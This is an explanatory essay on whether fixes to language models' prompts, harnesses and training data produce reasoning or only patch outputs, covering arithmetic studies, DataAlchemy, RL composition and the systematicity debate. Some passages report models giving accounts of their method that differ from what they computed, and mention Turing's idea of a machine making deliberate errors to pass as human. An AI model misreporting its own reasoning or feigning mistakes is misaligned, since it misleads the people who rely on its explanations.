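# Reasoning versus pattern reproduction in language models: what fixes to training data, harnesses and prompts show

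## What a language model computes and where a fix can act

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In early 2026, several of them failed the same easy question: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away? The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there to be washed. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, and it never recommended driving. When Jo added an instruction to set out the situation and the task before recommending anything, the model answered correctly 17 times out of 20.

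The model was the same program with the same stored numbers, and the instruction contained no new fact about cars. Perhaps the instruction got the model to reason. Or perhaps it steered the model from one familiar pattern of text to another, in which case the wrong answers may return when the question is asked in a different form. The same doubt applies to most repairs that people make to language models, and making progress on it requires knowing roughly what these programs do when they produce an answer.

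### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. It takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

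The way a model splits text into tokens can affect its accuracy a good deal. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on adding numbers of up to 100 digits. GPT-5 receives a long number in groups of three digits, with any one or two left over at the end. It added more accurately when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which makes no difference to a child adding by hand.

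A language model stores what it retains from training in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The weights stay fixed while people use the model. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM research scientist Marina Danilevsky says a model "doesn’t learn until you force it to", by training it again. A correction typed into a chat can influence the rest of that chat because it becomes part of the input, but the next user starts from the same weights as before.

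Training starts with pretraining, in which developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights a little at a time to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They don't write in a method for addition or any other task. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), models learn their own strategies during training, in a form their developers cannot read. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model further on example answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. RL suits mathematics and programming because a computer can often check the result.

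A chain of thought is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. Reasoning models are those trained, largely by RL, to write long chains of thought, and many chatbots offer this as a "thinking" setting. Each run of a model passes its input through a fixed number of processing layers and produces one token, so a problem with many steps may not fit into a single run. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result in the next run.

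A language model usually runs with text and software that the user doesn't see. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's messages. A prompt rule is a standing instruction in the text given to the model, such as "state the goal before answering". A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that gives the model its inputs, stores its notes, runs its tools and controls when the model is called again.

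### Where a fix can act

A fix here is any change that removes a known failure, whatever it does inside the model. It can act on the text the model receives, the harness, or the weights.

A prompt rule changes a model's input but not its weights. Both the rule and everything the model writes in following it become input for the tokens that come after. Jo's explanation of the car wash result is that once the model has written that the task is to get the car to the car wash, every later token depends on that sentence.

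*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) isolates the effect of written working on addition. It compares three successive versions of a small open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct: one saved after SFT, one after further training on preferred answers, and one after RL. Each version wrote out its working for a set of sums, then had to give final answers from working that another version had written. All three did better with the RL version's working, even though the weights of the version reading it had not changed. Dalton leaves open whether the readers calculated from the text, checked against it or copied an answer from it, which would be very different improvements.

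A harness also leaves the weights unchanged, but it can do part of the computation. In the experiments by Bie and colleagues, every model working unaided lost accuracy as the numbers grew longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution mostly did not, because it usually wrote a short program and had the harness run it. Its remaining errors came from failing to use the tool or miscopying the result. The harness did the addition when it ran the program, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that Gemini had learned to carry. Gemini still deserves some of the credit for writing a suitable program.

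New training data changes a model's weights but may not change the method they implement. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) reports on small models that learned three-digit addition and got only 10 to 15% of six-digit sums right. Further training on 500 six-digit sums raised accuracy to 94%, with tiny changes to the weights. We would expect this result if the models could already carry digits and only needed to extend the procedure to more columns. It is weak evidence on its own, since a small change to the right weights could also alter the method.

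With the large commercial models, it is hard to find out even what a model has learned. Danilevsky told IBM that these models would no longer get the car wash question wrong, because it had been discussed on Reddit and they had since learned it. They may have learned only the answer to that one question, or something more general about errands that require bringing an object along.

### Two ways to add

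*Beyond Accuracy* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024) defines reasoning as drawing conclusions from available information, and distinguishes how a system reaches its conclusions from how well it scores. In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Melanie Mitchell points out that someone who can reason about addition can solve 23+37 and any other sum. Reasoning, then, is reaching a conclusion through steps that follow from one another and would still work if the surface details changed. Pattern reproduction is answering by resemblance to training examples, whether or not the resemblance is relevant to the question. For example, a model might answer "walk" when a question gives a short distance and asks "walk or drive?", because the question resembles many others where walking is the right answer.

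The mechanism is the computation that turns a model's input into its answer. A patch is a fix that corrects the targeted outputs without changing the mechanism.

Addition shows why the answers alone may not reveal the mechanism. One machine could store a table of all 10,000 sums from 0+0 to 99+99 and look up each answer. Another could work through the columns from right to left. In each column, it would add the two digits and the incoming carry (0 or 1), write the last digit of the total, and carry 1 if the total is 10 or more and 0 otherwise. This machine would need 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 small rules. Both machines would score 100% on all 10,000 sums, so no further test on these sums could tell them apart.

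The table has no entry for 201+760, but the carrying machine gets 961 by applying the same 200 rules to one more column. Adding that entry to the table would be purely a patch, because it would fix the reported failure but 202+760 would still fail.

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) came close to running this test on a real but tiny language model. ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data in a way that matters to the task.) The model trained on all 10,000 two-digit sums, which together contain all 200 column rules, and got 92% of those sums right. It got almost no three-digit sums right. It did no better on the old sums with a zero in front of each number, as in 049+007, so at least part of what it had learned was tied to the positions of digits in the string.

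In two-digit addition, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if a carry arrives and 0 otherwise. In a later stage of the same study, after Shintani had dealt with the layout problem, the model still treated the hundreds digit as a signal that a carry had arrived, even in three-digit sums where it should have been adding the digits in that column. Extra training examples aimed at this confusion made the model prefer the correct digit to the one that signals a carry, but the same number of repeated old examples did not. The share of sums with every digit right rose only from under 1% to between 2.5% and 4.5%, because the lower digits were still wrong. Anyone judging by that score alone would have dismissed the fix, even though it had changed how the model handled the hundreds column.

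Larger language models seem to use neither imaginary machine's method. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36+59 and found that one path estimates the rough size of the answer, another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. The model described carrying the 1 when asked how it had done the sum. Evidently, a model's account of its method can come from how people explain arithmetic and have little to do with what the model computed.

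Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that Llama 3 and some older models do arithmetic with a large collection of rules of thumb, each of which makes some answers a little more likely. For example, one unit in the network responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, so it helps with 226−68. No single rule yields the answer, but enough of them together usually do. The researchers call this neither memorisation nor a robust algorithm, and they add that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

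A method of this intermediate kind can look like carrying for a long time. Models write an answer from left to right, but carries move from right to left, so a model has to choose the hundreds digit before it writes the tens and units. Looking one column ahead is usually enough, but not for 256+142 and 256+147, where the tens digits add up to 9 and the units decide whether the answer begins with a 3 (398) or a 4 (403). Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann found in *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) that the models they tested tend to get sums right when one column of lookahead settles the carry and often fail when it does not. Two random digits add up to 9 only one time in ten, so random three-digit sums would seldom expose the shortcut. Problems like 256+142 and 256+147, which look almost the same but need different answers, form a matched pair, which can expose the shortcut when hundreds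 of random sums may not.

Larger models had this weakness too. Most of the mistakes that Bie and colleagues recorded for Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model of 2025, were errors in carrying when a column added up to exactly 9 or 10.

### Three levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that understanding an information-processing system requires describing it at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents information and what steps it takes. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the algorithm or, in a language model, the components of the network.

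For addition, the computational level is just the sum. The table, the carrying procedure and the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku are rival descriptions at the algorithmic level, where researchers disagree. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating it, a much more orderly method than a collection of rules of thumb. Nikankin and colleagues regard related findings about periodic number features as one part of a less orderly mechanism.

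Researchers who study a model's implementation look for circuits, the subsets of its components that produce particular behaviours. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) took a small model that could add, copied its components into a larger model, and trained the larger model mostly on subtraction. The larger model used the copied circuits for both addition and subtraction.

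People who argue about fixes often don't notice that they are making claims about different things. A developer says the fix worked because the answers are now right. A critic replies that the model is still matching patterns. Someone else has looked inside the model and found the same components active as before. All three may be correct about the same model, because the first claim is about its answers, the second about its method and the third about its components.

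Current models are plainly capable. Bie and colleagues note that models from Google and OpenAI had won medals in international mathematics competitions while leading models were still getting long sums wrong. Capability belongs to the computational level, whereas the dispute about fixes is over how models produce their answers. This matters because how a model performs on problems that nobody has tested yet depends on its method.

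Examining a model's components doesn't necessarily reveal its method either. Dalton trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read the carries off the model's internal activity during addition, and they worked about equally well on the SFT and RL versions. But when Dalton altered the internal activity to flip a carry, the answer seldom changed as it would if the model were adding by carrying. One technique produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the SFT version and 12.5% for the RL version. Another, activation patching (which swaps in activity recorded on a different problem and is unrelated to the patches discussed above), never produced it. The models may use carries in a form that these techniques miss. However, a successful probe is evidence only that the information is present, and the model may get its answer some other way.

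## The case that fixes only patch the output

Looking inside a model so rarely reveals its method that people who regard fixes as patches mostly argue from how models fail. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The model fails when the surface details of a problem change, even though the same steps would solve it.
2. The fix supplies the missing case or strategy from outside.
3. After the fix, the model fails again on the next variation that nobody has treated.
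4. So the fix added coverage, meaning more cases that the model gets right, and not a general method.

Premises 1 to 3 are empirical, and they may hold for one model and fix but not for another. To establish premise 3 for Jo's car wash instruction, someone would have to try the instruction on other errands that require bringing something along. Jo's trials aren't evidence for or against premise 3, because they all used the same question.

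Premise 2 is true of almost every fix, but it supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Children also get the carrying method from outside, from their teachers, and can then add numbers that no teacher ever showed them. The important distinction is between fixes that supply one more answer and fixes that supply a procedure.

The premises don't prove the conclusion. A model could have a general method and still fail for some other reason, just as someone who knows long division may misread a 7. Continuing failures also don't prove that a fix left the method unchanged, as Shintani's work on the hundreds column showed.

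The argument is better read as an inference to the best explanation. If a model fails on one variation after another and nothing else explains the failures, it probably lacks a general method. Someone who knows exactly what was in the training data can rule out other explanations much more easily.

### The DataAlchemy experiments

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) gained that knowledge by training small models from scratch on an artificial task, in a setting they call DataAlchemy.

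Each problem gives a short string of letters and, usually, two operations to apply in order. Rotating moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. Shifting moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. The model writes the intermediate string and then the answer, and a program can check both. For example, if the model is asked to rotate and then shift APPL, it should write NCCY and then CCYN.

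The researchers then changed one thing at a time between training and testing. In the accuracies below, a response counts as correct only if both the intermediate string and the answer are right.

| Difference between test and training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| New combination of two familiar operations | 0.01% |
| One familiar and one unfamiliar operation | 0% |
| Only unfamiliar operations | 0% |
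| Strings of 2, 3, 5 or 6 letters after training on 4 | 0% |

The errors look like copying. The researchers asked one model, trained only on rotating and then shifting, to rotate HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC for the first step, but then shifted instead of rotating and answered HFCU. The correct answer was HUSP, because a second rotation reverses the first.

In another test, models trained on the two operations in one order had to apply them in the other. They got every final answer right but every intermediate string wrong. Rotating and shifting give the same result in either order, so the models could follow the familiar order and still reach the right answer. A benchmark that checked only final answers would have missed these errors. When Zhao and colleagues paired shifting with an operation that reverses the string, where order does matter, accuracy on the final answers fell to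 0%.

Changes in length produced similar errors. A model trained on four-letter strings gave a four-letter answer to a five-letter problem. Models that had learned two-step problems failed on one-step problems, which might seem easier.

To test changes of format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question. Accuracy fell as they altered more tokens, and insertions lowered it most. Some of these edits change more than surface detail. Deleting one of two operations, for example, turns a two-step problem into a one-step problem, so a model that fails may again be failing because of the change in length.

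A little SFT on the missing cases repaired much of this. The models quickly learned a new combination of operations when about 15 in every 100,000 training examples showed it. Zhao and colleagues still call SFT a patch. They argue that it slightly widens the range of familiar problems without giving the model any capacity for abstract reasoning. They found that SFT on new letter strings helped only with test strings close to the added ones, and no longer helped at a distance of three edits. Larger models learned the added cases faster but failed just as badly beyond them.

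These results support premise 3, but "patch" is a little too strong a word for the repair. The added examples covered only some of the possible strings, and the models then applied the new combination of operations to others. This is closer to learning a rule for that combination than to memorizing individual answers, though there is no sign that the rule helps with other combinations.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of their view. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the training set grows, it states:

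test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ

Here B is the largest possible error on a single problem, and Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). The theorem guarantees a low error when the two sets are similar, but it doesn't predict a high error when they differ. For entirely new problems Δ is 1, so the theorem's upper bound on the error is at least 2B, which rules nothing out because the error can never exceed B. The theorem is therefore consistent with a machine that learned from two-digit sums how to carry and gets every three-digit sum right. The case that fixes only patch the output has to rest on the experiments.

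### Objections to the experiments

The version of the paper that first drew attention used a model with about 600,000 parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that a model this small may be able to apply operations in sequence but not to break a sequence into parts and recombine them. He doubts that one can learn anything from the results about models thousands of times larger.

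The version that Zhao and colleagues published in July 2026 partly answers him. It includes models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and two existing models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (14 billion), fine-tuned on the letter task. On new combinations of familiar operations, Llama got 8.52% right and Qwen 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, both scored 0% on one-step problems and neither got above 0.3% on three-step problems, so size alone evidently doesn't solve the problem.

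However, both models learned the task from the same narrow examples as the small ones. Before fine-tuning they answered at random because they had never learned what the operation symbols meant. The experiment therefore shows what narrow fine-tuning teaches a large model, but not whether the same model could rotate a string twice if someone explained rotation in English, which would be much closer to how people use these systems.

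The narrowness also matters because narrow training data can fit a rule other than the intended one. In one test, the models trained on rotate–rotate, rotate–shift and shift–rotate, and then had to do shift–shift. Every initial shift in the training data was followed by a rotation, so a model could fit the data perfectly by always rotating after an initial shift, without reading the second instruction. The failure shows that the models didn't default to the intended rule, but nothing in the examples favored it.

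Goedecke also argues that the letter task is computation and not reasoning, because reasoning involves choosing between approaches and switching when one fails. The task does count as reasoning in the broader sense of following steps that carry over to new cases, and it is quite a good test of that. But a reasoning model can write that an approach isn't working and try another. DataAlchemy's fixed format doesn't allow this, so its models had no chance to notice and correct a mistake.

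His remaining objection is that people also rely on templates and reason badly outside their own fields, so the paper holds models to a standard that nobody meets. That is a fair objection to the word "mirage", but a weak defense of these particular models, because a person who can rotate a string once can surely do it twice.

The early version also included an example from a commercial chatbot. A Gemini model worked out that 1776 was a leap year and then concluded that the United States was founded in a normal year. In a test reported in The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered the question correctly. Single examples like this one go out of date quickly and are weak evidence for either side.

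### Whether reinforcement learning does better

Zhao and colleagues repaired their models with SFT, but developers of reasoning models rely heavily on RL. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compares the two on computer-generated problems. Models trained with SFT did well on problems like those in training and much worse on larger ones, while the performance of models trained with RL fell less as the problems grew.

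Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, is a clear example. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models were trained with RL only on puzzles with three or four numbers. With 32 attempts at each puzzle, a model with 1.5 billion parameters then solved nearly 70% of five-number puzzles, and models solved around 40% of six-number puzzles. Thirty-two attempts is generous, and the model could already solve some of these puzzles before RL, but this is still very different from scoring 0% because a string has one extra letter.

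Combining separate skills seems to be harder than handling longer problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised pairs of mathematical skills separately through RL. They often solved more than 69% of problems on each skill, but in almost all cases failed when a problem required both. Accuracy on problems that required a new strategy mostly stayed near zero.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found more transfer in programming. After RL, a small Qwen model wrote fully correct simulations for 60 to 70% of problems combining features that had appeared only separately in training, such as a box that rotates and a box that moves. Before RL, it had solved almost none. The paper's explanation is that a programmer can merge two pieces of simulation code, whereas combining two mathematical skills may require a new idea. Here too, the success rate stayed near zero on problems with qualitatively new kinds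 of motion.

The effect of RL may also depend on what the model learned beforehand. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL improved performance on problems with three to five parts only if the earlier SFT had included some two-part problems, even though the model could do each part separately without that training. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work in which RL did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

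Premise 3 is therefore false for some fixes. A model that goes from almost no correct answers to 60% on combinations absent from its training has learned to solve more than the cases it practised. Sceptics can reply, with some justification, that these improvements all tend to stop where a problem needs an approach the model hasn't practised.

### The older dispute about systematicity

Philosophers and psychologists debated neural networks in similar terms long before chatbots. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property of thought systematicity. Someone who learns a language from a phrase book might know one of these sentences but not the other, but fluent speakers don't have gaps of that kind.

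Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that a system which builds sentences from symbols by rules explains this easily, because the same rule produces both sentences. They accepted that a network can learn to treat the two sentences alike. But different training could produce a network that handles only one of them, and nothing in the network's design rules this out. They therefore objected that the design doesn't explain why people's behaviour is always systematic.

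In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni took up the challenge by training a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a long series of small invented languages. In each language, the network saw a few examples and then had to interpret new instructions. If "dax" stood for a red circle and "fep" for doing something three times, "dax fep" meant three red circles. The meanings changed from one language to the next, so memorising them did not help. To do well, the network had to work out each word's meaning from the examples and combine the words correctly.

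Lake and Baroni then gave people and the network the same new language. People got about 80% of the answers right. The network did about as well, and it made some of the same kinds of mistake.

This is a strong result for those who defend neural networks. An ordinary network, with no built-in rules for handling symbols, combined new words much as people do. If training can produce systematic behaviour, it is not obvious why it matters that the design doesn't guarantee it.

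A follower of Fodor and Pylyshyn can accept all of these findings. The behaviour came from training that Lake and Baroni designed to produce it, and the same network would have behaved differently after different training. The network also failed on kinds of generalisation it hadn't practised, including more complex sentence structures. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had made much the same reply in 1990, when they wrote that the task was to explain why systematicity is necessary, not to show that a network can achieve it.

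Both sides can claim the result because they are answering different questions. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked what a design guarantees, while Lake and Baroni showed what a trained network can do. Someone deciding whether to trust a repaired model cares mainly about the second. But the first also matters in practice, because without a guarantee from the design, someone has to test whether a model that handles one case also handles similar ones.

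In DataAlchemy, Zhao and colleagues trained their models on a few fixed combinations, and the models could succeed by memorising them. Lake and Baroni, by contrast, kept changing the language until memorising no longer worked. New training data may well be just a patch when it consists of the failing cases, and more than a patch when it varies enough that only a general method will fit.

### What leading sceptics argue now

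Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, calls it "approximate retrieval" when a model works out an answer from similar questions and answers in its training data without having seen the exact question. A model that does this can pass a test made up of questions it has never seen and still lack the ability the test is supposed to measure.

Kambhampati's own evidence comes largely from planning problems, such as stacking blocks in a given order. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024), he and two colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt helped only when they closely matched the type of problem, and that the benefit shrank as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. In 2025 he and other colleagues objected to calling a model's intermediate text "thoughts", partly because a model can also produce correct answers alongside text that makes no sense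 as reasoning.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute is more concerned with how researchers test models. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her keynote at a major AI conference in 2025, she describes giving people and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. Solvers had to produce the output grid and state the rule behind it. When the models' grids were right, their stated rules were the intended ones about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The models' other rules were either wrong or fitted the examples without capturing the intended idea.

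These results suggest that the models had grasped the idea less often than their accuracy implied. They don't quite prove it, because a model might have used the right rule and described it badly. Claude's description of carrying the 1 showed that a model's account of its method can be inaccurate.

Mitchell told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that human-like intelligence has to deal with novelty, which requires models of the world and the use of analogy. She didn't think language models had that capacity yet, but she doesn't dismiss what they have achieved. A few months later, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she discussed an AI solution to the unit distance problem, the mathematician Paul Erdős's question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The solution brought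 together two areas of mathematics in an unexpected way, which Mitchell called creative.

She was unsure what it showed about the model's method. Nobody outside the developer knows how many wrong paths the model explored or how it recognised the right one. She also said she didn't know how to talk about transfer to new problems when a model has trained on everything, especially in mathematics.

Her uncertainty is a problem for both sides, because if nobody can say which problems are out of distribution for a commercial model, its successes can't prove that it generalises and its failures can't easily prove that it doesn't. Zhao and colleagues list the secrecy of commercial training data among the limits of their work.

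Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well near their training examples and poorly beyond them. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this statement about the distribution of prime numbers since 1859. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it shows general intelligence.

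Marcus gives much of the credit for the proof to Alpöge, who guided the work for months, and to Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Alpöge and Claude could also draw on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics written in Lean. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus therefore likens the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, a spectacular success that carried over to very little else.

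He criticises the proof for being 250,000 pages long, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later said this figure was a joke. The proof is about 60,000 pages long, which is still far too long for anyone to read comfortably. The organisations behind Lean and mathlib have confirmed that it is correct.

The proof rules out a crude version of the patch argument, in which a model can only repeat answers from its training data, because the training data contained no proof to repeat. Approximate retrieval is harder to rule out. Claude may have combined many familiar steps, while Lean rejected the bad combinations and Alpöge chose the direction. If it did, such a process can reach results that mathematicians had failed to reach for more than 160 years, so calling it pattern reproduction would no longer tell us much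 about what it can't do. Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue leads to a more specific prediction, that the ability will not carry over to work where no program can check each step.

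## The case that better answers are what matters

People could test Marcus's prediction about where models will succeed next without agreeing on what counts as reasoning. Many people who build language models would prefer the whole argument to be about claims that can be tested this way. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI calls it "more interesting and more productive" to discuss what models can do than to discount it because of how they do it.

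People who hold this view point out that nobody can observe another person's reasoning directly, so we credit one another with reasoning because of what we say and do. They add that critics who deny that a model's reasoning is "genuine" have no agreed test for what is missing. They also think that a gain that holds up on new problems is all anyone wanted from reasoning.

If a fix gets the car wash question right but fails on the next errand, the answers have barely improved, and a defender of this view would reject it as quickly as a sceptic would. The defender would test the fix by trying more errands rather than by looking inside the model.

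### Turing's test

Turing (1950) gave the classic statement of this view in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

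One critic, Geoffrey Jefferson, had said that to count as thinking, a machine would have to write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had done so. Turing replied that, by this standard, nobody could know that anyone else thinks, and that people avoid the problem by following a "polite convention that everyone thinks".

Turing compared his game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion", so he didn't mean that any fluent answer should count. In his example, an examiner asks why a sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. The candidate says "spring" wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the candidate says nobody wants to be compared to one. Each question depends on the last answer, so a candidate who has memorised a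 few answers soon runs out of them.

Turing also noticed that explaining how a machine might do something rarely impresses people, because they find the method "rather base". People may well react this way when they hear that a language model predicts tokens.

However, Turing's game measures resemblance to people rather than the quality of answers. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The reply, after about 30 seconds, is 105621. The right answer is 105721, and leaving out the carry into the hundreds column produces this error. Turing doesn't comment on it, but he says later that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

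### Judging models as we judge people

In early 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in the journal *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their main argument about method. We infer that other people understand from how they behave, without looking inside their heads, and although no single test is decisive, the evidence accumulates. They think the same standard should apply to machines. They accept that general intelligence has no sharp boundary, but they say that people have it and pocket calculators don't.

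Erika Johnson's article about the argument, written for the university where Chen and his colleagues work, describes three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert work such as winning a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad, and revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and his colleagues think leading models have reached the first two. At the first level, other researchers at the university found in 2025 that judges in a Turing test identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans.

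Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, replied that people and language models are not equally mysterious black boxes. Engineers built the models to predict tokens, and he thinks this explains their behaviour without appeal to intelligence. Showing that a model is intelligent would require evidence that its known mechanism can't fully explain what it does.

Vannacci's standard is too strict. Knowing that the table of sums and the carrying machine both produce digits doesn't tell us which method either one uses. Similarly, "it predicts tokens" describes a model's task, at what Marr called the computational level, but not the algorithm it uses. The standard would also deny intelligence to people once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. Vannacci is right, though, that what we know about how models came to exist can affect what we should infer from their answers.

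### What the mathematical results rule out

The best evidence for judging models by their results comes from mathematics. In May 2026, six months before the Riemann proof, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem in a single attempt. There was no stored answer to retrieve in either case.

A proof is also an unusually good case for this view, because its validity doesn't depend on where it came from. Once Lean has checked every step, a mathematician can rely on the theorem without trusting Claude or knowing how it works.

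The results don't show how the models reach their answers. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that a model trained on problems with checkable answers doesn't have to learn a general reasoning process. It may be enough for the model to learn what the steps usually look like and combine them into something plausible, which a program can then check. Marcus's explanation of the Riemann proof also relies on a checker.

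That explanation fits the unit distance proof less well. When Quanta asked whether Lean or some other outside method had helped produce it, Bubeck answered that the model reasons as a human would, and that humans don't use Lean when they reason. If so, no program was rejecting bad steps along the way, and the model must have done any selecting itself.

Outsiders can't easily check how the model did this. OpenAI published a summary of the chain of thought, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. Even the original text might not show how the model did it, because in a 2025 study of openly available reasoning models, 30 to 60% of the written steps had very little effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

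Turing considered the objection that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work hadn't simply grown from what they had been taught. If recombining learned material counts against Claude, it may count against most mathematicians too.

### People also match patterns

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared 142 people with 46 language models on everyday cause and effect. They gave both groups short scenes with a missing word and two possible completions. In one scene, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the choice is whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. The correct answer is north, because turning around doesn't move the painting.

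People got only 71% of the answers right, and details that should have made no difference affected their accuracy. They got 58% right on compass questions about nearby things such as paintings, and 64% on the same questions about distant things such as cities. The model that matched people best, a small Google model called Gemma-4-12b, got 61% right overall and did worse on much the same kinds of question. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, its performance correlated with people's at 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match.

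In a later set of scenes, some coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. About 79% of people correctly said that the coffee gets colder. When the researchers changed the coffee to stew, fewer than 1% said that it gets colder.

This might not be a failure of reasoning. Someone who reads that Ali turned on the stove may reasonably assume that the stew is about to go on it, and Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their scenes are somewhat ambiguous. The result still supports their claim that people answer from everything a scene brings to mind and not from its abstract form, but some of the answers may not be mistakes. Carelessness doesn't explain all the answers counted as wrong, because in a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong when they saw it again.

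The researchers then examined the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They applied activation patching to each head, using versions of the scenes that changed either only the content, such as a mountain in place of the painting, or the relation that mattered, such as south in place of north. This let them distinguish heads whose influence on the answer depended mostly on content from those whose influence depended mostly on the abstract relation.

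As the content-sensitive heads were switched off, the model's answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the abstract heads reduced the similarity less than switching off heads at random. The pattern also held across 15 models taken together, so the content-sensitive components seem to have caused the human-like answers.

According to the University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’*, models also extend language patterns by analogy with remembered examples, much as people do.

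Anyone who says that a model isn't reasoning because irrelevant content affects its answers should therefore say the same of people. But Studdiford and Lupyan examined the internal workings of only the models. They infer that people use a similar mechanism because people give similar answers, and the two sides disagree about whether similar answers imply a similar mechanism.

Someone who wants better answers also isn't looking for a model that resembles people. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, and both resembled people less than weaker models did because they avoided common human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan couldn't inspect the mechanisms of the best models, so they draw no firm conclusion about whether those models reason more abstractly. They also found abstract heads in the models they did inspect, and note that people can step back and recognize their own errors.

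### How steps can grow out of patterns

*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) argues that pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning are two ends of a spectrum, and that a model's position on it depends on how much earlier text the model needs to choose the next token.

To solve −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122, a student can subtract 10 from both sides to get −4(2x + 13) = −132, then divide by −4 to get 2x + 13 = 33. A student who writes out each new equation can choose the next operation by looking only at the last line, whereas one who writes only "subtract 10, divide by −4" has to keep the original equation and every operation in mind.

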